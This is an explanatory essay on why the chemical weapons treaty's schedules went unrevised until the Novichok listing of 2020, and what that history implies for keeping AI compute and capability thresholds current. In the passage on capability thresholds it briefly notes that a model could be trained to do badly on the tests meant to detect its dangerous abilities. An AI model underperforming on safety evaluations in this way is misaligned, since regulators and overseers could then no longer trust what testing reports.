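# The slow revision of the chemical weapons schedules and the problem of keeping AI thresholds current

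## What the chemical schedules and AI thresholds are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports 193 member states and contrasts the treaty with its predecessor, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of chemical weapons but let governments make and store them. The Convention took effect in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what member states must declare and open to inspectors. According to the OPCW's consolidated text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the schedules first changed on 7 June 2020, 23 years after the treaty took effect and two years after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that the schedules did not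 include.

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have begun to set similar thresholds. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, and others only to models that show some dangerous ability in testing. AI changes quickly, so a threshold may soon make less sense than it did when legislators set it. The chemical schedules are a precedent worth examining because they also set a technical boundary in a legal text, and they went unchanged for two decades despite having a procedure for revision.

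### Three lists, sorted by danger and by use

Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The nitrogen mustards and the plant poison ricin are in part A of Schedule 1. Part A of Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, and part B includes ordinary industrial feedstocks such as phosphorus trichloride.

The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. For Schedule 1, governments must consider whether a chemical has a history as a weapon or otherwise poses a high risk. It can pose a high risk because its structure is close to that of a chemical already in the schedule, because it is sufficiently toxic, or because it is the precursor in the last step of making a Schedule 1 agent. Governments must also consider whether it has "little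 or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3, the mildest of the three, is for chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including some with a history as weapons, such as phosgene. Governments weigh these factors without a formula for deciding which chemicals to list.

Listing a chemical matters because Article VI of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) requires each state to subject scheduled chemicals, and the plants that handle them, to the treaty's verification measures. These measures are stricter for some schedules than for others.

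Schedule 1 comes close to a ban. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than one tonne in total. Most production must happen at a single small facility with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The state must describe a new facility to the OPCW's permanent staff (the Technical Secretariat) at least 180 days before work starts. Inspectors and fixed instruments then monitor the site. A state may transfer the chemicals only to another member state, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them to a third country. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything.

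Declaration and inspection under the other two schedules depend on quantity. The OPCW text requires a plant site to declare a Schedule 2 precursor if it makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne in a year. The threshold is 100 kilograms for most of the toxic chemicals in part A and one kilogram for the hallucinogen BZ. Inspections start at ten times those amounts, and trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty is forbidden. A plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical must declare it above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above 200 tonnes. The Secretariat chooses which of these sites to inspect partly at random.

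All these rules and procedures apply to a newly listed chemical. When states added agents to Schedule 1, guidance from the OPCW (2020) referred to the declaration rules already in place.

Some entries name one chemical, while others cover a whole family of chemicals that share a described structure. Costanzi thinks the family entries have helped the schedules last because they cover related compounds that chemists have not yet developed. He also thinks some families are too broad. Inspectors spend time at textile plants on flame retardants that do not appear useful for making nerve agents.

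### The ban is wider than the lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the schedules, defines a chemical weapon. Toxic chemicals and their precursors all count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine.

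This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, allows chlorine at a waterworks but prohibits packing it into a bomb. It also prohibits a government from storing far more of a poison than any research could need, even if the government claims the poison is for research. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not any schedule lists it. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

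An unlisted chemical can be a banned weapon and still escape routine declaration and inspection. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule because too many people need it. Costanzi reports that most of the chemical attacks in Syria after it joined the Convention in 2013 used chlorine. All of these attacks broke the treaty, but joining it had not restricted Syria's access to the gas.

The gap is different for an unlisted nerve agent, which has no large civilian market to conceal it. When inspectors take samples at a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW text directs them to check for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals. That instruction does not cover an unlisted agent, however lethal it is.

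States must also declare plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, gives the thresholds as more than 200 tonnes a year in general, or more than 30 tonnes at a single plant for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A few kilograms of a new nerve agent would fall far below these thresholds. The treaty also allows a state to request a challenge inspection of another state it suspects of a breach, but these inspections are not part of the yearly routine.

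### Counting computation

AI rules also need a way to decide whom to look at, and many of them do it by counting calculations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of calculation on a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. A developer running 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10^26.

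Training compute is the computation that goes into making a model. Most estimates count only the last big training run, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of data. They leave out later refinements and inference compute, which is the computation used each time somebody runs the finished model. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader measure that includes refinements made before release.

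A compute threshold is a rule that applies once a model's training compute passes a stated number of FLOP. Most of the debate is about two thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce risks, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act's threshold covered some existing models, including GPT-4, while the order's threshold, about five times GPT-4's training compute, was meant for the next generation.

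AI thresholds count the arithmetic used to train a model, although people worry about what the model can do. Part of the reason is that, under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as training compute, data and model size increase. Practical abilities tend to improve too, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do sums, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a usable but rough measure of ability.

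Compute thresholds also give early warning, because a developer can work out the FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data, both settled before training begins. It then knows in advance whether the law will apply and can put safeguards in place, such as protection against theft, while training is still under way. The Convention provides early warning in much the same way, by requiring 180 days' notice for a Schedule 1 facility and yearly declarations of planned Schedule 2 production. A regulator can check the FLOP figure afterwards against records of chip use. Small companies and universities fall below the threshold because they cannot afford runs of that size.

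A capability threshold, by contrast, applies once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous or advanced thing, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Testers may score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, or they may attack it with whatever methods they can think of (red-teaming). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all adopted policies that tie their safeguards to such results. Capability is a much more direct measure of risk than a FLOP count. But, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, testers can establish it reliably only once the model exists, they have no standard method, and failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. The article recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which models to test.

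That filter can miss small specialist models, which can be dangerous with very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known agents, and others were new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. MegaSyn would very likely fall below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. The chemical schedules have a similar gap, because they might well not list one of the new compounds, although the general-purpose criterion would ban it if anyone made it as a weapon.

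### A molecule and a FLOP

Governments can change the schedules by a simplified procedure, without a full treaty amendment and the ratifications it requires. The text is in *Article XV Amendments* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The table compares this procedure with the arrangements for AI, and the comparison is an inference from the two sets of rules.

| | Chemical schedules | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
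|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Presence on a list, then kilograms or tonnes | FLOP used in training | Results of tests on the model |
| What crossing the line triggers | Declaration and inspection; limits on transfer for Schedules 1 and 2 and on production for Schedule 1 | Reporting, risk assessment, testing and security duties | Safeguards named in the law or company policy |
| Who can change it | Member states, by the simplified procedure | The legislature, or a body with delegated power, such as the European Commission for the 10^25 figure | Whoever wrote the rule, often the company itself |

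The Convention's list of chemicals fell behind, but only by leaving chemicals out. Its tonnages, which a compute threshold most resembles on paper because both are plain quantities, have not been the problem. A listed chemical stays as toxic as it was. A kilogram of ricin is no more poisonous today than it was in 1997, so its entry needs no revision on that account. A new production route could make an unlisted precursor important, but that would call for a new entry and leave the old ones sound.

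A FLOP figure lacks this stability because it measures an input. Developers keep finding better training methods, so the same capability needs fewer FLOP each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP can therefore do more than one trained with the same compute could when the EU chose that threshold, so models with abilities the threshold was meant to catch now fall below it.

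Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold, some of them with models no longer considered advanced. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 when the article appeared. A fixed figure can thus become too loose and too strict at once, even if no one invents a new kind of AI. The chemical schedules never had that problem, so their history is a limited guide to keeping AI thresholds current.

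People who want AI rules to last can take one of three lessons from the slow revision of the chemical schedules. One is that any law that sets a threshold should also let an official body change it without amending the law. Another is that the law should rely on a general prohibition, as the general-purpose criterion provides for chemicals, and use lists and figures only to decide whom to inspect. The third is that no procedure can keep a compute figure current, so the rules should be based on something else.

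## Why the schedules did not change until 2020, and how they then did

The right lesson depends on why the schedules did not change for 23 years. If the legal procedure was too slow, the obvious remedy is a faster one. If governments had a workable procedure and did not use it, they might not have used a better one either. Most of the delay came before the procedure started. No government proposed a change in the 21 years before October 2018, when three governments made the first proposal. The change took effect 600 days later, a period equal to about 7 per cent of the time the original lists stood.

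### The simplified procedure

Member states can change the Convention in two ways, and the ordinary one is hard. According to the rules reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, at least a third of the member states must support holding a special Amendment Conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against it, and every state that voted in favour must ratify it before it takes effect.

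The drafters gave the technical annexes an easier route. A change to an annex may follow the simplified procedure if it concerns only administrative or technical matters, and every change to the schedules must follow it. (A few parts of the annexes, including the rules for challenge inspections, are off limits.) The steps are these:

1. A member state sends the text of the change, with the information needed to judge it, to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes both on to all the other members.
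2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates what it would do to the treaty and how the treaty works in practice, and circulates the findings.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a smaller group of states that the full membership elects, recommends adopting or rejecting it.
4. Member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation becomes the decision. If even one does, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session.
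5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

The Director-General's 60 days run inside the Council's 90, so a change that nobody opposes takes 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, or about a year. No parliament has to ratify it, and no state can opt out of it. An objection delays the proposal but does not defeat it. The length of the delay depends on when a state objects, because the Conference normally meets once a year, in late November. An objection in October causes little delay, but one in the spring can hold a change up for more than half a year.

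Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules. If the OPCW's own staff or scientific advisers think a chemical should be added, they have to wait for a government to propose it.

### Two decades without a proposal

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War in a secret programme called Foliant. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew about the programme and the agents by the 1990s, while the schedules were still being drafted, but chose not to mention either in the negotiations. Those governments feared that doing so would expose their intelligence sources and that publicity about a new class of nerve agent would help other countries or groups to make it. So the Convention opened for signature in 1993 with no Novichok agents on its schedules.

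Both worries outlasted the negotiations. A government that wants a chemical listed must describe it to every other member, including any that it suspects of having the weapon, and the resulting schedule is public. Listing a secret weapon therefore reveals something about it, a problem most regulators don't have when they publish what they regulate. Nobody has documented that this reasoning held back a proposal in the 2000s, but when delegates finally discussed a change in 2018, they frequently brought up the risk of spreading knowledge, according to Alexander Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Kelle was a senior policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019 and wrote his account for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

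Secrecy explains less of the delay after 2008–2009, when Vil Mirzayanov published *State Secrets*. Mirzayanov was a whistleblower who had worked as an analytical chemist in the Soviet programme, and his book gave chemical structures for the agents, which Western governments had been keeping quiet.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of experts who advise the Director-General, looked into the matter in 2011 while preparing for a review of the treaty. It found nothing it could verify. According to Kelle, different publications gave different structures for the same supposed agents, and many of the molecules had no number in the standard registry of chemicals and no experimental data behind them. Russian papers and patents from the late 1960s and early 1970s did describe some of the compounds, but they did not connect them with weapons, and any uses they mentioned suggested pesticides.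 The Board found no reliable toxicity figures and no tested advice on detection, treatment or protective equipment. The available information had hardly improved when the Board looked again in 2018.

Under the guidelines for Schedule 1, governments should consider how toxic a chemical is and whether it has a history as a weapon. The people who had made the Novichok agents knew the most about this, but Russia has always denied researching or producing them. Any Western government with good intelligence had its own reasons to keep quiet. That left the Board with a whistleblower's book and reference works that contradicted one another.

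Still, the lack of published data cannot fully explain the delay, because it did not stop the 2018 proposal. The sponsors illustrated their two new entries with chemicals that had never appeared in the open literature on Novichoks. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision that adopted the proposal, gives "No known CAS Number" for both, meaning that the registry did not contain them. The guidelines list factors for governments to consider but set no standard of proof. A willing government could have made much the same proposal in 2009, but it would have had to accuse Russia, at least by implication, of hiding a weapons programme, and it would have had no victim to point to. The general-purpose criterion may also have made the matter feel less urgent, since a Novichok made as a weapon was illegal whether or not it was listed.

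### The same procedure in quieter times

The Novichok amendment was the first change to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz call it the first modification of the treaty, but governments had already used the simplified procedure at least twice on another annex, which sets out the rules for inspections and transfers.

The earlier of those changes concerned saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that accumulates in shellfish. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it for legitimate work, but the treaty's limits on sending Schedule 1 chemicals abroad hindered them. OPCW (1998) describes a technical seminar on present and future needs for saxitoxin and on how the transfer rules affected its use. The seminar was meant to help the Executive Council, which already had the problem on its agenda. Governments resolved the problem by adding a paragraph on transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic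 purposes, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

The ministry's treaty register dates the change to 9 March 2000, but the OPCW's consolidated text of the Convention gives 31 October 1999 and states that the addition was made under Article XV. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) also gives the October date and reports that Finland timed its own new law to start the same day. October 1999 was only 30 months after the Convention took effect. If the usual 180-day wait applied, governments had finished deciding by early May 1999, when the Convention was two years old.

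A change made for Libya went faster still. The Convention let countries convert old chemical weapons factories to peaceful use, but only until 29 April 2003. Libya joined after that deadline, in February 2004, and wanted to convert its former plant at Rabta to make vaccines, and medicines for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from the summer of 2004, republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop, the American, British, Italian and Libyan delegations planned to submit a formal proposal in mid-July. They had lobbied the Council's members individually and in small groups during its previous session.

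The Council backed the change in October (OPCW, 2004). Scoop's *Cablegate*, a later cable, reports that those four delegations and the Tunisian one persuaded the last few holdouts, chiefly Russia, late in the session, and that India and Pakistan also needed long discussions. The change was in force by January 2005 (OPCW, 2005). If the delegations kept to their plan, the whole process took about six months. The 90-day objection period would have taken up nearly all the time between the Council's decision and the change's entry into force, so the Council must have shortened the usual 180-day wait, as the procedure allows.

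The procedure could therefore move quickly, even when Russia was initially opposed. But the saxitoxin and Libyan changes each loosened a rule, had an obvious beneficiary, and did not imply that another member had broken the treaty. A proposal to list Novichok agents had none of these advantages, so the speed of those changes is weak evidence of how such a proposal would have fared in, say, 2005.

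### From Salisbury to the Conference

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and his daughter fell ill from a nerve agent. The British government blamed Russia and later charged two Russian intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement. An OPCW team collected its own samples at Britain's request, and independent laboratories confirmed British scientists' identification of the chemical. In its report the OPCW called it a toxic chemical and did not use the word Novichok, which its official publications generally avoided from then on.

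Even after a confirmed attack, more than seven months passed before anyone submitted a proposal, partly because the process was unfamiliar and no delegate had ever seen the schedules change. On 4 April Guatemala asked the Secretariat whether the incident might call for the Article XV procedure, which according to Kelle was the first time a member state had raised the idea. Two weeks later Italy called for scientific advice leading to "necessary measures", and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. None of the three submitted a text. Kelle remarks that the governments asking the Secretariat to prepare an amendment did not fully appreciate that the request for an amendment had to come from a member state.

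In May the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice on new nerve agents and invited governments to send what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent papers and patents that its diplomats had cited as signs that Western countries invented the agents, but Kelle finds that the documents did not support that claim. The Board could not verify which structures were real Novichoks, but it found no commercial use for any of the families it reviewed. It recommended that governments consider changing the schedules.

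On 30 June, three days before the Board's report came out, the agent caused another poisoning in nearby Amesbury. Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess had found a discarded perfume bottle, and Sturgess sprayed her wrists with the contents. She became ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

The formal steps then ran as follows. Most of the dates come from OPCW's decision on the joint proposal and its matching decision on Russia's proposal, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The date of the objections comes from Kelle, and the day counts are calculated from the dates.

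| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a joint proposal | 226 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its own package | 270 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 285 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
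| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects the Russian package | 358 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both texts | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General announces the approval | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 826 |

Published accounts disagree on a few of these dates. Costanzi and Koblentz date the joint proposal to 25 October, which is when the OPCW circulated it, and both they and Kelle date the Russian package to 30 November. In one passage Kelle says the changes took effect on 20 June 2020, but the correct date is 7 June. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives that date, which is 180 days after the announcement of 10 December.

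The officials met their deadlines but used nearly all the time available. The Director-General delivered the evaluation of the joint proposal on day 59 of 60, and the Council decided on day 90 of 90. In January, Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on the joint proposal but let the decision pass, then objected with about five days of the objection period left. On the same day, Burundi objected to the *rejection* of the Russian package, which the rules also permit, so both texts went to the Conference in November.

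Without an objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objections delayed the change by roughly eight months, slightly longer than governments had taken to produce a proposal after the attack.

On 30 April Russia suggested talks with the American, Canadian and Dutch sponsors of the other proposal to merge the two. The talks went ahead, but the sponsors refused to merge the texts and insisted that the Conference consider each one separately. The obstacle to agreement was one of the five parts of the Russian proposal, a group of 14 compounds that the Director-General had found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that part in September, and in November the Conference approved both texts together by consensus.

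Costanzi and Koblentz call the outcome a victory for diplomacy, given that the same governments were bitterly at odds over chemical attacks in Syria. The outcome also suited all the governments involved, since each side got its own text into the treaty. Russia could accept the listing of the agents without admitting anything, because the word Novichok does not appear in the schedules.

The long run-up may have allowed Russia to avoid declaring a chemical weapons research centre. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began. States do not have to declare dismantled facilities that once worked with the newly listed chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out in April 2020 that if the buildings were gone by June, Russia would never have to report them.

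The drafters wrote a procedure for changing the schedules, but the OPCW noted in its guidance that they included no explicit provisions on what states must declare after a change. The Secretariat therefore set out the duties of states in four situations, which depended on whether a state had already declared a Schedule 1 facility and whether it did any work with the new chemicals there.

### Whole families or single chemicals

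The rival proposals differed in content as well as sponsors. The joint text described two families of chemicals, each with a fixed central group of atoms and four positions around it that can hold carbon chains of many shapes, up to ten atoms long.

Kelle estimates that this covers about 3 × 10^11 possible structures. A chain of one to ten carbon atoms can take 879 forms if it may branch but not close into a ring. Two of the four positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two positions are interchangeable, so they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 different pairs. The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760, or just under 300 billion. If rings and salts are included, the number has no upper limit.

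Russia's version of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms, which left seven chemicals. Its package also included one further Novichok agent, listed individually, the 14 compounds it later withdrew, and two families of carbamates. Carbamates attack the same enzyme in the nervous system as Novichoks but are chemically unrelated. The United States had studied them as weapons during the Cold War but never fielded them, and the US Army held patents on them from the 1980s. Russia thus proposed broad entries for compounds from American research while keeping the Novichok entries narrow.

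If a schedule entry names one molecule, a weapons chemist can alter a single side chain to make a compound that isn't listed. An entry that covers a whole family of chemicals makes that much harder. Russia objected that some of the billions of structures in the joint text might not be very toxic, especially those with the longest chains. The objection is fair, since inspectors already visit textile plants because older entries are too broad. It matters less here because the Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial use for any of these families, so the entries would affect few if any ordinary factories.

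Listing whole families of chemicals also let the three sponsoring governments bring a secret weapon under inspection without printing its exact identity in the treaty. This partly addressed the fear that had kept Novichoks off the lists, though the sponsors did not advertise the advantage. The chemicals they gave as examples had chains of nine and ten carbon atoms, at the far end of the permitted range. Their diplomats said that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the two families only in speeches supporting the proposal.

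Schedule 2 already covered some of these agents by accident. Kelle notes that several of the chemicals in both proposals fitted an existing entry written for a family of precursors. These chemicals, which did not include the Salisbury agent, had therefore been subject to declaration and inspection since 1997, although under milder rules than Schedule 1 would have imposed.

In the final text, the Secretariat merged Russia's seven chemicals into the two broad families, which became entries 13 and 14 of Schedule 1. Russia's additional Novichok agent became entry 15, and the carbamates became entry 16. Entry 15 covers only one molecule. Costanzi and Koblentz recognized this weakness before the changes took effect, and in April 2020 they urged governments to widen the entry into a family and to add a closely related Novichok family that Mirzayanov had described but neither proposal had included.

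### The next poison

In August 2020, within three months of the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was still not on any schedule. OPCW laboratories analysed his samples at Germany's request. The molecule combined features of the family in entry 14 with features of the single chemical in entry 15. Drawing on later work by Costanzi and Koblentz, Alvira (2022), in *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, traces the omission to the amendments made after Salisbury. Those amendments had concentrated on Novichoks with one type of chemical branch, and the agent used on Navalny apparently had another.

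That description fits the missing family that Costanzi and Koblentz had pointed out four months earlier. Governments had just revised the list, so the problem this time was the revision's narrow scope rather than slowness. The relevant structures had been in print for more than a decade.

Kelle concludes more broadly from the episode that no list will ever be complete. Costanzi and Koblentz would write wider entries and give customs officers and inspectors a searchable database, so that people without a chemistry degree could tell whether an entry covers a given molecule. The facts of 2020 favor their approach, since the extra family they asked for would probably have covered the agent. But Kelle's point does not depend on that case, and a later one supports it.

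No wider entry followed, and governments spent the next year arguing about blame. Russia had first suggested that the OPCW send a team to help clarify what had happened. The Director-General repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready, but it never went. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the treaty's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions, and it accused several European governments of misusing the Convention. Fifty-five states repeated the request the following month. The agent used against Navalny was still not on the lists when Alvira wrote in April 2022.

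Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, five governments announced that a different poison was "highly likely" to have caused his death. Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) reports that national laboratories found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a toxin from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The governments also informed the OPCW's Director-General that Russia had breached the Convention.

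Schedule 1 lists two toxins from living things, saxitoxin and ricin. It does not list epibatidine, which is unrelated to the Novichok families and would not have been covered by any extension of them. Russia rejects the accusation. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia told the OPCW that epibatidine falls outside the Convention and that the organisation therefore has no business considering it. According to Meduza, the Russian representative argued that toxins belong solely under the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the listing of saxitoxin and ricin in Schedule 1. Russia could hardly have made the argument if epibatidine had been listed too, so a listing is useful even for a poison that is already illegal to use.

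Listing the poison earlier would probably not have exposed it before it was used. An assassin needs far less than the 100 grams a year that a research laboratory may make without declaring it, and a state planning a murder would be very unlikely to declare the poison anyway.

Governments have so far responded to epibatidine by improving their ability to detect such poisons. In October 2026 the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supported a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories to analyse toxins of biological origin. By the Conference of 23–27 November, the Council had unanimously backed a decision to strengthen that capacity, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The British delegate called for substantial reform of the inspection system at the treaty's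 next review, in 2028. The delegate also wanted the OPCW to anticipate technical change "rather than react" to it.

The two British statements and the agenda in TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* do not mention a proposal to add anything to the schedules. The agenda covers the budget, elections to the Council and international cooperation. If a government has proposed a further change since 2020, these accounts do not record it, even though two more poisons from outside Schedule 1 have come to light since the last change took effect.

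## The view that thresholds need a built-in power of revision

Governments added the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules only after one of them had killed Dawn Sturgess. The same could happen with AI thresholds. If changing a threshold requires rival governments to agree, they may not do so until somebody has been hurt, so an AI agreement should let a technical body revise thresholds before then.

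The governments that knew most about the Novichok agents had reasons to keep quiet, and the same could happen with a compute threshold. If a company found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computation, it would be the first to know that the threshold was now too high, and it would gain by keeping quiet. Its government might gain too. To propose a lower threshold, a rival government that suspected the breakthrough would have to make an accusation, probably without proof. This parallel is an inference from the chemical record. The published calls for revisable AI thresholds argue mainly from the pace of technical progress.

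The Convention already had a fairly quick revision procedure, but only a national government could start it, and no new entry could bind anyone while governments were still arguing. Supporters of revisable thresholds therefore have to ask for more than a quick procedure.

### Calls for a figure that moves

Baker (2023) gives an early version of the idea in a footnote to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagines a few leading AI countries agreeing that certain high-risk training runs need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. A compute threshold could determine which runs count. Ideally, Baker adds, governments would keep updating the threshold so that it still covered high-risk development as better algorithms reduced the computation required. Baker does not specify which body would do the updating.

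Baker's main subject is nuclear inspection, which offers a second case of rules that improved only after a scare. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear facilities that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Two cases don't prove a general pattern, but they suggest that the chemical schedules were not an isolated case. For AI, Baker advises building a limited inspection system early and giving it flexible authorities, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to.

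*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats compute as a first filter for domestic regulation. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model's risks. Tests of what the model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler think the filter can be rough, but that regulators should keep adjusting it. Regulators might lower the threshold as algorithms become more efficient. They might raise it if they learn that the models it catches pose little risk, or if cheaper computation has brought small developers into scope and made oversight costly. The right level also depends on the number and skill of malicious actors and on society's ability to cope with an attack. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also calls for an updating mechanism.

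How often the figure should be revised is less settled. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that Heim and Koessler would revise it as often as "every couple of months". The OPCW's Executive Council has longer than that to make a recommendation on a single proposed change.

Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed proposals for international treaties and found suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. That spread is an argument for revision, since most of these figures must be badly wrong and nobody can yet show which. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers working above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test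 advanced models, could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's structure is meant to be flexible enough to follow new research.

Someone still has to work out the new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that meets regularly and regulators who can act quickly on its advice. The panel would rely on a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched the performance of earlier leading models with less computation, that would be a reason to adjust the threshold.

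Al Ramiah and colleagues would not let the same tests trigger a pause directly, because no test can find a danger that nobody has thought of. To measure efficiency, the tests need only show that a known level of performance now takes less compute. They are still imprecise enough that the panel would have to leave a substantial safety margin. Although the proposal does not settle which tests to use, it does give the panel something to measure.

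### A draft agreement with its own technical body

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text, with commentary, of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

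The draft sets three FLOP limits. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European Union's figure. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a finished model further, mainly to prevent large improvements to existing models. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

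Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, so a secret training run above the ban's limit would be very slow.

The ban would have covered models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave room for better algorithms. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. They call their figures guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

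Once the agreement was in force, an Executive Council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body headed by a Director-General. The Council would start with the United States and China as members and could add others. The rules for changing the agreement would depend on the kind of change.

| Change | Who makes it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a FLOP limit, the permitted size of a chip cluster or the boundary of restricted research | The Director-General, with immediate effect | It lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and any Council member can veto it |
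| Ordinary change to a FLOP limit or technical definition | The technical body | Any Council member can veto it |
| Amendment to the agreement's purposes or government | The Council, by consensus | Any Council member can refuse; other countries have no vote |

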